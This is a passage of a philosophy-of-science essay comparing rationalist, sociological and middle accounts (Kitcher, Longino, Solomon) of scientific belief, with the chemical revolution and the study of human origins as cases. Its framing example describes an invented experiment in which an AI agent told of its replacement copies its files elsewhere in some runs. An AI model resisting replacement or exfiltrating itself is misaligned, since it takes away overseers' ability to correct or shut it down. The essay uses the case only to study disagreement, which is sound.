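# Kitcher, Longino and Solomon on scientific agreement and disagreement, tested on beliefs about AI risk

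## Rationalist and sociological explanations of scientific belief

Philosophers and sociologists of science have long disagreed about why scientists accept the theories they do. One tradition explains acceptance by evidence and argument, and another by causes that shape belief in any walk of life, such as training, professional interest, politics and social ties. The philosophers Philip Kitcher, Helen Longino and Miriam Solomon each developed an account between these extremes, in which evidence and social causes both help explain what scientists believe. They tested their accounts on episodes from the history of science, mostly ones whose outcome is now known. The dispute over AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or lasting loss of human control) is a harder test of the three accounts and of both extremes, because its outcome is not yet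 known and able people disagree about it.

In an invented case, two equally able researchers, Ada and Ben, read about the same experiment. An AI agent in a simulated office came across an email about its replacement, and in 12 of 100 runs it copied its files to another machine. Ada concludes that more capable systems will probably resist human control, and she thinks a catastrophe is quite likely. Ben concludes that the agent acted out a familiar story from its training data, and he puts the risk of catastrophe near zero. Both have read the numbers correctly, so why do they disagree?

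### The rationalist answer

Rationalism about science is the view that evidence and argument explain why scientists accept good theories, and that social causes explain only errors. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, quotes the philosopher Larry Laudan's 1977 version of this as a rule, which says that sociologists may explain a belief if and only if its rational merits cannot explain it. The study this leaves to sociologists is called the "sociology of error". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) places Alvin Goldman, Susan Haack and James Brown in the same camp. They hold that scientists follow what they judge to be the best evidence, and that science is bad when something else has prevailed.

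Some impressive cases support this view. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan describes how astronomers settled the shape of the earth. Newton's mechanics implied that a rotating earth must bulge at the equator, while the followers of Descartes expected a perfect sphere, or one stretched towards the poles. Early in the eighteenth century the Academy of Sciences in Paris sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure it. The people who assembled the data mostly sympathised with the Cartesian side but still read the result as a win for Newton, so a forecast based on their sympathies would have been wrong. Laudan spells out the rule they seem to have followed: when two theories make conflicting predictions and a test presupposes neither, accept the one that predicts correctly and reject the other.

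A rationalist has to judge how well Ada and Ben each reasoned before explaining their beliefs. If Ada reasoned better, her reasons are enough to explain her belief, but Ben's needs a social explanation. Perhaps his employer sells AI agents, or his friends find talk of extinction embarrassing. If the rationalist decides that Ben reasoned better, his reasons explain his belief, and Ada's may be put down to the influence of her friends. A rationalist might also find that the experiment provides too little evidence for either conclusion, in which case both beliefs need a social explanation.

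### The strong programme

Earlier sociologists had mostly left natural science alone. Karl Mannheim and Robert Merton, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts, both exempted it from the social influences they found behind other beliefs. That changed after 1962, when Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gave the scientific community a large part in explaining how theories change. At the University of Edinburgh David Bloor, Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin took the idea further than Kuhn had. Bloor called the result the strong programme, and in 1976 he gave it four tenets, which Iseda sets out in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*:

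- Causality: sociologists look for the conditions that bring a belief about. Social causes are among them, but Bloor expected other causes to work alongside.
- Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones.
- Symmetry: "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs".
- Reflexivity: all of this applies to sociology too.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. A rationalist can accept impartiality without much difficulty, explaining Ada's belief by her reasons and Ben's by his salary, because impartiality only requires that both beliefs be explained. Symmetry rules this out because it requires the same type of cause for both. It also rules out saying that people came to believe a theory because it was true, if their opponents' belief is explained by a different type of cause.

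In *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor told Briatte that symmetry means being equally curious about true and false beliefs. Critics have often taken it to mean that all beliefs are equally good, but Bloor rejected this, saying that the rule makes no sense unless some beliefs are true and others false. He also called it indefensible to read the strong programme as a claim that evidence and the material world have no influence on scientists. The programme is radical because, as Freedman explains, Barnes and Bloor hold that standards of good evidence themselves come out of social life, and that "really rational" means only what some community accepts as rational. On this view, evidence does influence Ada, but other people taught her what to count as evidence.

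An Edinburgh sociologist would ask both researchers which field trained them, what that field accepts as a good experiment, and whom they would have to contradict to change sides. Ada might turn out to have trained in computer security, where a single successful break-in is a finding, while Ben trained in experimental psychology and learned to distrust any behaviour that had shown up only in an artificial setting. This would explain both researchers' beliefs in the same way, without insulting either of them.

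Freedman accepts the relativism but rejects the symmetry rule anyway. She asks what "same type of cause" means, and whether a commitment to good reasoning is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. A person who checks a belief against a standard arrives at it differently from someone who never checks, even if the standard is entirely human-made. This looks right. If "type" is broad enough to include everything psychological and social, the symmetry rule excludes almost nothing, and if it is narrow, the rule fails in ordinary cases like Freedman's. Her objection doesn't undermine the method of asking the same questions of both sides without letting a judgment about who is right determine the answers.

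### Underdetermination

Much of the argument between the extremes is about how far evidence can settle a question. Evidence underdetermines a belief when it is not enough to settle what one should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of somebody who spends \$10 on apples at \$1 each and oranges at \$2 each. You can rule out that they bought six oranges, but you cannot tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

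The same thing happens with curves. If a function $f$ passes through data points at $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then so does

$$f(x) + c\,(x - x_1)(x - x_2)\cdots(x - x_n)$$

for any number $c$ whatever. A further data point eliminates infinitely many of these curves, and infinitely many others still fit.

A second difficulty goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. They need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, so when the prediction fails, the failure alone does not show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, but it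 did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers could not have known from the two anomalies alone which one called for a new planet and which for a new theory.

Ada and Ben are in this position. To get from "12 runs in 100" to a view about catastrophe, they need further assumptions, such as that an agent's behavior in a simulated office is a fair guide to its behavior in a real one. Ada accepts this assumption, but Ben does not. The experiment tests the view and its assumptions together, so they cannot use it alone to decide which to give up. This problem may be temporary, since evidence from real offices could bear directly on the disputed assumption.

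The philosopher Mary Hesse thought it "only a short step" from underdetermination to sociology, since if logic and data leave the choice of theory open, social factors presumably settle it. Laudan agreed that deductive logic leaves infinitely many theories compatible with any finite evidence. But he argued that scientists also use rules that go beyond deduction, such as preferring theories that make surprising predictions correctly, and that in a case like the shape of the earth those rules do settle the choice. He also replied that underdetermination concerns logical relations between statements, and that nothing follows from it about what causes people's beliefs. John Norton is harsher in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), where he calls the general thesis little more than speculation, built on an impoverished account of inductive reasoning.

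The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination argues that Laudan's case is incomplete. Laudan's main target, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, counted the rules of good reasoning among the beliefs open to revision, so Laudan cannot simply assume them. But the entry adds that a gap between evidence and theory does not show that social interests fill it.

Laudan seems to be right about the general argument, but he concedes that the available evidence and rules sometimes don't determine which theory to accept. For example, if the only evidence is the apparent positions of the planets, whatever supports Copernicus also supports Ptolemy. AI risk currently looks much more like this case than like the question of the earth's shape. When the evidence rules out some theories but leaves more than one, two people can disagree without either having made an error, and a social cause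 can lead someone to accept one of the remaining theories without that belief being a mistake. Neither the extreme rationalist view nor the extreme sociological view can easily accommodate this, which is why the accounts between them are useful.

### The accounts in between

Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social dimensions of scientific knowledge groups philosophers by how they respond to the sociologists' findings. It calls the rationalists isolationists, because they try to keep principles of good reasoning separate from anything social. Reconciliationists think that an orthodox account of knowledge can absorb whatever the sociologists got right. Kitcher's account is the most developed example. He allows researchers all sorts of motives during inquiry but applies a universal standard of rationality at the end. Integrationists use the sociologists' findings to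 rework the ideas of rationality and objectivity. Longino makes criticism within a community part of what knowledge is, and Solomon assigns rationality to communities instead of individuals.

Longino is a party to the argument, and the labels reflect her diagnosis of it. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001), she traces the whole stalemate to an assumption shared by both extremes, that a practice cannot be both rational and social. She finds traces of this assumption in Kitcher too. In *The Third Way* (2002), Kitcher objects that he, Goldman and Haack had already combined social interaction with standards of good method. He sees Longino's real advance in her view that the sciences need not add up to one complete account of nature. The labels are useful, but only as a rough guide, since Longino counts Goldman and Haack among the isolationists while Kitcher groups them with himself.

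### Explaining a belief and judging it

A complete history of how Ada and Ben arrived at their views on AI risk would explain why they hold those views, but it would leave open whether the evidence supports them. Ben might turn out to be right even if he merely copied his supervisor, and Ada might be wrong even if she weighed everything with great care.

Laudan insists on discussing good reasons separately from causes. This fits a little awkwardly with his 1977 rule, which makes the type of explanation depend on whether the belief is judged rational. The strong programme deals only with causes. Freedman describes it as strictly descriptive, meant to explain belief without advising scientists.

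The three middle accounts, by contrast, lean toward evaluation and advice. Kitcher gives a standard for when a change of mind is rational, and Longino gives norms for how a community ought to handle criticism. Solomon's *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* ends with recommendations that an administrator could act on, such as targeted grants and prizes for neglected approaches. All of this may be sound, but it does not yet explain why Ada is in one camp and Ben in the other. It is therefore fair to ask whether these accounts explain anything. The answer may well differ from one to another, since each author does attach a causal story to a historical case, and Solomon in particular reports which scientists took which side and what inclined them to it.

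An account that explains a dispute should pass three tests. First, it should predict who believes what from facts about people other than their opinion on the matter in dispute. An account fails this test if it starts from Ben's doubt about the risk and then credits him with whatever assumption makes that doubt sensible. Second, it should predict what sort of event would shift Ada's opinion, and whether the same event would shift Ben's. Third, people should be able to apply it before anyone knows who is right.

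That last test matters a great deal for AI risk, and a dispute over gravitational waves illustrates it. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detector had picked up these waves, which Einstein's theory predicts. Other groups could not repeat the result, and by 1975 physicists agreed that something had been wrong with Weber's experiment. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose study Iseda summarises, argued that the reasoning in such cases is circular, because one can't tell whether a detector works without knowing what it should detect, and can't know that without a working detector. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they relied on such things as a laboratory's reputation, a colleague's personality and even nationality. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin answered that they had ordinary scientific reasons. Some groups had used Weber's own type of data analysis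 and still found nothing, and Weber had admitted an error in his analysis. Collins replied that he had never called the physicists unreasonable and had claimed only that reasonableness is itself a social category.

During that dispute, nobody could explain the beliefs of Weber's critics by saying that they had seen the truth, because the truth was what they were arguing about. Symmetry therefore ruled out no explanation that was available at the time. Franklin's answer does show that a rationalist can explain beliefs without appealing to their truth, as long as people can assess the quality of the reasons at the time. With AI risk even that is harder, because Ada and Ben disagree about what would count as a fair test. A rationalist who wants to call one of them the better reasoner must first take a side on that question, whereas a sociologist can start by asking both of them where they learned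 their standards.

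## Kitcher and the chemical revolution

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed in phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from things as they burned. By 1804 chemists had abandoned the theory, and most thought that burning things absorb oxygen, as Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier had argued. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines how the change would have gone if every chemist had been perfectly reasonable. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the phlogiston theory has a probability of 0.51 given the evidence, and Lavoisier's theory has a probability of 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two figures. As soon as the news spreads, every chemist in Europe switches to Lavoisier's theory.

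Kitcher calls this community of chemists irrational, even though none of its members has made a mistake. A ruler who wanted the chemists to find the truth would not have put all of them on one theory in the morning and all of them on the other in the afternoon, when the two theories were almost equally good. She would have wanted some of them to be slower to see which theory was ahead. What is reasonable for each scientist can therefore be bad for the group, and stubbornness or ambition, which a rationalist treats as sources of error, might help the group.

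One might try to avoid this conclusion by saying that everyone could believe the better theory while some people work on the other one. Kitcher replies that a person who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to spend years on a theory she thinks is probably false. She has a reason only once she considers what her colleagues are doing. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston long after most other chemists had given it up. Kitcher agrees with Kuhn that this was probably unreasonable of Priestley, but he thinks it wasn't bad for chemistry.

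### Three models of how a debate ends

Kitcher built a full theory of scientific change around this idea in his 1993 book *The Advancement of Science*. He starts from a scientist's "individual practice", which includes much more than her beliefs. Zamora Bonilla (2000), in *El naturalismo científico de Ronald Giere y Philip Kitcher*, lists its parts as the language she uses at work, the questions she thinks important, the answers she accepts, the patterns of explanation she allows, and her standards for which methods and colleagues to trust. A community's "consensus practice" is what its members' practices have in common, together with its social organisation, such as who has authority over whom. It also includes everything the members would agree on if they followed up their trust in one another, which is far more than any one of them could know.

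Practices change through encounters with nature and conversations with colleagues. The two are hard to separate, because what a chemist sees in a flask depends partly on what other people have taught her. Priestley called one gas "dephlogisticated air" and Lavoisier called it "oxygen", each naming it according to his own theory.

Kitcher then compares three models of how a community settles a dispute. In the rationalist model, scientists care only about finding the truth. Each reasons well and independently, and the debate ends when they all reach the same conclusion. In the antirationalist model, scientists also have other goals, and they differ in background and in what they have seen. The winners never reason better than the losers. They win by gathering enough power to shut the others out, and afterwards they write a history in which argument decided the matter.

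His own compromise model has five conditions:

1. A community has made its decision once enough sufficiently powerful groups within it have changed their practices in the same way.
2. Scientists usually have other goals as well as finding the truth.
3. Members of the community differ in their practices, their inclinations and what they have seen and heard.
4. Early in the debate, the eventual winners usually reason no better than the eventual losers.
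5. The debate closes when an argument becomes widely available that is markedly better than the reasoning on the other side. The winners gain power mainly because other people take up this argument and recognise its merits.

An antirationalist could accept the first four conditions, but would want to extend the fourth to the whole debate. Kitcher sides with the rationalists on the fifth, which limits how far he can follow the strong programme's symmetry rule. Like an Edinburgh sociologist, he could give the same sort of explanation for both sides' beliefs in the early phase. At the end, he explains the majority's belief by a good argument and the holdouts' belief by something else. Flores Rabasa (2011), in *La dimensión social de la racionalidad científica*, points out that Kitcher and Laudan don't deny that beliefs have causes when they reject a sociological explanation, because an argument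 that someone has understood is also a cause.

### The External Standard

The fifth condition requires a way to tell when one piece of reasoning is markedly better than another. Kitcher's test is the External Standard, under which a change of practice is rational if and only if the process behind it succeeds at least as often as any other process humans have ever used, across the relevant range of situations. A process succeeds when it leads to progress, which for Kitcher means better concepts, explanations or questions. In 1993 he thought of progress as an increasingly accurate account of the kinds of things in nature and how they depend on one another, though he later gave up the idea that the sciences are working towards a single complete account.

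Suppose that chemists who weigh everything before and after a reaction improve their practice in 70 cases out of 100, that chemists who follow their teachers improve theirs in 40, and that no other process does better than 70. Because the standard applies to the process, a chemist who relies on weighing is rational even in the 30 cases where it fails, though she may end up with a false belief. A chemist who follows his teacher is irrational even when the teacher happens to be right.

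A sociologist would object that nobody can apply this standard until the dispute is over. To count a process's successes, you have to know which changes were progress, and we know which changes in the 1780s were progress because we have modern chemistry. At the time, Priestley and Lavoisier would each have judged progress by his own theory and counted the successes in his own favour.

Kitcher has a partial answer. His standard defines what makes a change rational, and a change can meet it before anyone can prove that it does. People can also use earlier cases to estimate how reliable a process is. In 1785, for example, chemists could know that a good balance was more reliable than a teacher's opinion without knowing whether phlogiston existed.

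But this answer depends on how we describe the process. The astronomers who kept Newton's theory and looked for an unknown planet were right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan. We could say they used one process with a mixed record, or two different processes. We can't apply the External Standard until we decide which, and people on opposite sides of an unresolved dispute will tend to decide differently. The objection is therefore strongest where there are few earlier cases to learn from.

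### How Lavoisier won

The phlogiston theory explained a good deal. According to the theory, wood and metals contain phlogiston and give it off when they burn or rust, and a metal that has lost its phlogiston becomes a powder called a calx (now called an oxide). Lavoisier held that burning and rusting materials take something in from the air. His best evidence was that the combined products of burning weigh more than the thing that burned.

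Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, considers Kitcher's account the best attempt yet to show that the phlogiston theory failed on the evidence. Kitcher admits that at first neither theory clearly fitted the facts better. He also recognizes that Lavoisier's opponents, who are often supposed to have ignored the weighings, had a sensible reply to them. They accepted that burning takes something in from the air but insisted that phlogiston comes out at the same time. In the compromise model, this is the early phase, and neither side's reasoning was at fault.

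Phlogiston theorists ran into trouble when they tried to work out the details. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan suggested that a calx contains water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), and that oxygen and hydrogen combine into one or the other depending on the temperature. But chemists could get no fixed air out of a calx at any temperature unless it contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan's explanations became more tangled, and he eventually gave up the theory. By the mid-1780s, Kitcher argues, Lavoisier had a consistent account that covered far more of the experimental results than any version of the phlogiston theory did. Any chemist could follow the argument, and it closed the debate.

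The chemists who kept defending phlogiston helped to build the case against it. In 1783 Priestley used a large burning lens to heat lead calx in "inflammable air" (hydrogen). The calx turned back into lead and the gas disappeared, which Priestley took as proof that the calx had absorbed phlogiston. Lavoisier replied that oxygen from the calx must have combined with the gas to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he could not have noticed if more had formed. When he repeated it over mercury, he found the water. If every supporter of phlogiston had given it up in the 1770s, nobody would have tried Kirwan's repairs to the theory and found that they failed, and Lavoisier's case would have been weaker.

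Chang still thinks Kitcher's explanation fails, for two reasons. The first is that Kitcher refutes Kirwan's version of the phlogiston theory and assumes that the other versions would fare no better. But in 1784 Henry Cavendish published a version in which hydrogen was water combined with phlogiston, and oxygen was water deprived of it. Chang finds no contradictions in this version, and it accounted for the water in Priestley's experiment. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide by experiment between his theory and Lavoisier's.

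Second, Kitcher passes quickly over Lavoisier's own failures. Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, but nobody could extract any from muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid), which contains none. He also believed that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, which held it as a weightless fluid called caloric. But gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, since its oxygen is in solid form.

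Chang also argues that chemists did not all go over to Lavoisier at once. He names 24 people who resisted some or all of the new chemistry, and sorts them into die-hards, fence-sitters and younger critics. The list is useful evidence against a sudden mass conversion, but it overstates the resistance a little. Chang presents it as a list of dissenters after Lavoisier's textbook of 1789, though three of the 24 (Bergman, Macquer and Scheele) had died by 1786. Most of the younger critics were not defending phlogiston either. Thomas Thomson, for example, found Lavoisier's explanation of combustion inadequate but did not want to return to phlogiston. Humphry Davy, who attacked Lavoisier's views on acids and heat, did consider various systems that would have revived phlogiston, and until at least 1810 some people hoped he would restore it. Kusch, in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*,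 disputes Chang's reading of the whole episode. There is also a case that by 1790 and 1791, when many chemists were changing sides, a full comparison of the available theories strongly favoured the new chemistry.

Chang thinks phlogiston declined because chemists were gradually coming to see substances as combinations of stable building blocks, which they could track by weight, and phlogiston did not fit this view well. Chang's history does give antirationalists some support. Lavoisier and his allies ran a well-organised campaign, with a new journal, new chemical names and a good deal of control over the Academy of Sciences in Paris, and by 1796 the German chemists who still held out were close to being outcasts. But Chang finds that nationality, age, politics, class and profession do not separate the people who accepted Lavoisier's theory from those who rejected it. If the campaign had been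 the main cause, phlogiston should have come back after Lavoisier was guillotined in 1794 and his circle slowly broke up, but it never did in any strength.

So the compromise model holds in a weaker form. It fits the early phase of the chemical revolution well. It also fits the end, if the question is only whether chemists should keep phlogiston. But the argument that settled this question was slower and more diffuse than Kitcher suggests, and it did not vindicate everything in Lavoisier's system.

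Even a perfect fit would not show how often science works like this. Dupré (1995), in a review of *The Advancement of Science*, calls Kitcher's three main cases, Galileo, Lavoisier and Darwin, the crown jewels of the history of science. They are good evidence against the claim that science never progresses, but they give little idea of how often it does or in which fields we should expect it to. Kitcher could reply that he called the work preliminary and asked for more historical studies of the same kind.

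Shanahan (1997), in *Kitcher's Compromise*, carried out one of these on a less famous case. Biologists had often explained animal behaviour as being for the good of the group, and in the 1960s they rejected the simple form of this idea. Shanahan applied the compromise model to this change and concluded that its weaknesses are common to all philosophical models of scientific change, and that philosophers should claim less for such models. This is a good reason not to treat the five conditions as a law. They can still serve as a checklist for each new dispute, since a condition that fails at least shows where that dispute departs from the pattern.

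### Dividing a hundred chemists

The compromise model relies on people staying divided long enough to produce a good argument, even if each of them can see which side is ahead. Kitcher's 1990 paper uses mathematics to explain why people would stay divided in an easier case, the choice between two methods.

A community of chemists wants to know the structure of a very important molecule. Method I uses X-ray photographs to rule out possible structures, and method II uses guesswork and toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with method I. Since they are all thoroughly rational, they all use method I, and they have not yet found the structure.

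Let the chance that method $i$ succeeds with $n$ people working on it be

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

Here $p_i$ is the promise of method $i$, its chance of success with unlimited effort, and $k$ measures how quickly the method's chance of success rises as workers are added. Each additional worker adds less than the one before. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

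Suppose there are $N = 100$ chemists, with $k = 0.1$, $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.3$. If all of them use method I, their chance of success is about 0.50. Taking ten people off this crowded method lowers its chance by less than 0.0001, while the same ten people give method II a chance of 0.19. It pays to go on moving people until one more worker would add the same amount to either method:

$$p_1 k e^{-kn} = p_2 k e^{-k(N-n)}$$

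Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives the best number of workers for method I:

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

With these figures $n$ is 52.6, so the best division is 53 chemists on method I and 47 on method II, and the chance of success rises to about 0.795. The result doesn't depend on the assumption that only one method can work. If the two could succeed independently, the same division would still give about 0.65. Dividing the community stops being worthwhile only if $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$ is at least as large as $kN$, which happens when the community is small, the methods respond slowly or one method is far more promising. Here the difference is only 0.51, while $kN$ is 10.

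How could a real community get near this division without a ruler to assign people? Kitcher's answer is selfishness. Suppose the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Your own chance is then your method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. A chemist on method I gains by switching if

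$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}$$

and the same reasoning applies in the other direction. A division is stable when nobody on either method would gain by switching:

$$\frac{p_1(n)}{n} \ge \frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_2(N-n)}{N-n} \ge \frac{p_1(n+1)}{n+1}$$

If all 100 chemists start on method I, each has a 0.005 chance of winning the prize. The first to switch to method II raises her chance to 0.029, so others follow until 63 are on method I and 37 are on method II. They stop there because switching would lower a chemist's chance from 0.0079 to 0.0077 if she is on method I, or to 0.0078 if she is on method II.

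| Chemists on method I / method II | Chance that method I succeeds | Chance that method II succeeds | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 (each picks the better method) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 53 / 47 (best for the community) | 0.498 | 0.297 | 0.795 |
| 63 / 37 (prize-seekers) | 0.499 | 0.293 | 0.79 |

The prize-seekers put too many people on method I, because each of them considers their own share of a method's chance of success and ignores how little they add to that chance. But this barely lowers the community's chance of success, and the prize-seekers still do much better than the high-minded chemists who all chose the better method.

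### When a large community gets stuck

This happy result depends on the first few workers achieving a lot. Many methods need a critical mass of people before they produce anything, and for these Kitcher uses an S-shaped curve:

$$p_i(n) = \frac{p_i\,(3n^2 - 2n^3/kN)}{k^2N^2} \quad\text{for } n < kN$$

The chance stays at $p_i$ once $n$ reaches $kN$, where $k$ is now the share of the whole community that a method needs to reach its full promise. If $k$ is 0.3 and the other figures stay the same, a method needs 30 of the 100 chemists. The best arrangement gives both methods at least 30 people, for a chance of success of 0.80, and it would be stable if the chemists could reach it. They can't reach it if they all start on method I, because the first to leave would cut her chance of the prize from 0.005 to 0.001. Nobody leaves, so the selfish community is as badly off as the high-minded one. In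 a community of ten, where a method needs only three people, the first to leave would raise her chance from 0.05 to 0.078.

Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who, when changing methods, can bring a whole group of graduate students along. If a laboratory of ten switches together, each member's chance of the prize rises from 0.005 to 0.0078, and after that individual chemists improve their own chances by switching too. Some local autocracy can therefore make a large community more flexible.

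For theories, as opposed to methods, the calculation has to allow for the possibility that everyone is working on a false one. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the two theories are true, adding up to 1, with the first slightly ahead. If everyone works on the first theory, the community gains $u_1$ if it is true and loses $u_1$ if it is false, for an expected value of $(q_1 - q_2)u_1$. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount $u_2$ when the true theory overcomes its problems and the false one, after a fair chance, does not. It gains nothing if the dispute remains open. Let $p$ be the chance that a true theory with enough people working on it overcomes its problems. Dividing is better when

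$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, as in the noon fable, the community should divide as long as $u_2$ is more than 4% of $u_1$. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, it should never divide, because $u_2$ would have to be larger than $u_1$. The inequality assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, which Kitcher admits is very optimistic. Urgency also counts against diversity, because a high value for acting at once on the right theory makes $u_1$ large.

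### What the chemists would have to know

Dupré dislikes the last chapter of the 1993 book, where Kitcher extends these models. He suspects that anything worth saying in them could be said in plain English, and he worries about experts who hide behind technical language when they advise on public policy. He is right that the figures are invented and that no funding agency should copy them. But without the mathematics, it would be hard to see that selfish chemists come within half a percentage point of the best result in one case and get completely stuck in the other, when the two cases differ only in the shape of a curve.

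Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) examines how the prize is awarded. In real science, the priority rule gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. This makes no difference in Kitcher's example, where only one method can succeed. When both methods might succeed, people on the weaker one are rewarded only if the stronger one hasn't succeeded first, so the priority rule draws more people to the stronger method than a rule that rewarded every success would. Strevens argues that society should usually want this, because discovering the same thing twice adds little. His argument seems less convincing when the first result is doubtful and a second method would check it.

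Kitcher's chemists also know how many people are using each method and what its chance of success would be with any other number of users. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), argued that real scientists know neither of these things, and ran computer simulations in which the scientists knew less. The results of Kitcher's and Strevens's models did not hold up, and under some conditions they were reversed. To see how this could happen, suppose all 100 chemists learn on the same morning that nobody is using method II. Each has a reason to switch, but if they all do, the community's chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

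Kitcher anticipated part of this in 1990, when he replied that scientists have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded, and that his exact probabilities idealise it, much as philosophers idealise everyday judgments of how well the evidence supports a theory. The simulations suggest that a rough sense may not be enough. But *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes how scientists also respond to what they learn from others and to grants, prizes and prestige, and so coordinate without anyone planning it. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) gives more weight to institutions, both inside and outside science, and doubts that an invisible hand produces all of this coordination. For example, a funding agency that reads every application can see that nobody is using method II and pay ten people to start.

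### Disputes that are still open

On Kitcher's account, we should expect both sides of an unsettled dispute to include people with mixed motives and different backgrounds, and neither side to reason noticeably better than the other. If Ada and Ben are at this stage, knowing which of them has a financial interest in the answer won't show who is right about AI risk, because some of the people who turn out to be right will have had poor reasons.

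Kitcher gives a clearer idea of what would end such a dispute. Kirwan gave up phlogiston after a series of new results had each forced him into another special assumption, while the other side could explain the same results without any. Ben would be in a similar position if AI agents went on resisting replacement in one setting after another and he had to find a different innocent explanation each time. So would Ada if agents that misbehaved in simulated offices behaved well in real ones year after year and she had to keep explaining why the danger had not yet appeared. If prominent people on one side began to change their minds against their own interests, and gave the same argument for doing so, that would be a strong sign that the dispute was closing.

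Kitcher says much less about who takes which side. His third condition is that people differ, but he doesn't say which differences would put Ada in one camp and Ben in the other. His prize-seekers are interchangeable, so he can predict that 63 chemists will use method I but not which 63.

The compromise model also does not predict when a dispute will end or guarantee that it will. It helped the chemists that Lavoisier and Kirwan both trusted a balance, even though they disagreed about what burning was, and that any chemist who doubted a weighing could repeat it in an afternoon. Ada and Ben, however, do not yet agree on which experiments would fairly test their views.

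## Longino and the study of human origins

Archaeologists have found chipped stones left by early human ancestors, some of them near fossil bones. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino compares two accounts of human evolution that anthropologists have drawn from the same stones and fossils. One is called "man the hunter". Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather* sums it up as the view that hunting was a major driver of human evolution and that only men hunted. Its proponents see the stones as weapons and butchering tools. They argue that hunting in groups favoured intelligence and cooperation, and that males' canine teeth shrank because males now threatened one another with weapons.

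In the 1970s Nancy Tanner, Adrienne Zihlman and other anthropologists proposed "woman the gatherer" instead. Females needed the most food when they were pregnant or nursing, so they had the most reason to invent tools. The first tools were probably digging sticks and containers, which have since rotted. The surviving stones were good for digging up roots and pounding plants. On this account, canine teeth shrank because females preferred to mate with less aggressive males.

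### From a stone to a hunter

Neither account follows from the stones alone. We can describe a stone's size, its edges and where it lay without mentioning men, women or the causes of evolution. To get from the stone to man the hunter, an anthropologist has to add some assumptions:

1. Our ancestors used the stone on animals and not on plants.
2. The ancestors who hunted were male.
3. Hunting shaped human evolution more than anything else our ancestors did.

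If we assume instead that they used the stone on plants, that the gatherers were female and that gathering mattered most, the same stone supports woman the gatherer. Longino calls beliefs like these background assumptions. The philosopher K. Brad Wray explains in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* (1999) that she thinks people take one thing as evidence for another only if they already believe something that connects the two, so a person with no such belief could learn nothing about hunting from the stone.

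This gap is harder to close than the one between data points and a curve, because the points and the curve concern the same quantities. Data and hypotheses often don't, as Longino points out in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*. For example, the data may be correlations while the hypothesis is about causes. No purely formal rule can then determine which hypothesis the data support.

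Social values enter through the assumptions. The positivists, an older generation of philosophers, accepted that a scientist's values might influence which ideas she thought of, as long as she used only the evidence to decide which ones to keep. But an anthropologist who grew up thinking of men as the active sex may not notice that he is assuming the hunters were male. His values then affect what he takes the evidence to show, even though he measures every stone correctly and has no wish to prove anything about men. Longino uses woman the gatherer mainly to expose the assumptions behind man the hunter. Woman the gatherer needs assumptions too, and she does not conclude that it is true.

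Values can also affect the standards people use to compare theories. Kuhn's list of what scientists want from a theory included accuracy, simplicity and consistency with theories they already accept. Longino compares it with a list drawn from feminist writing about science. This second list also includes agreement with the data, but it favours novelty and theories with many kinds of causes. In 1970, consistency with accepted theories would have counted in favour of man the hunter, but novelty would have counted against it.

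### Checking an assumption

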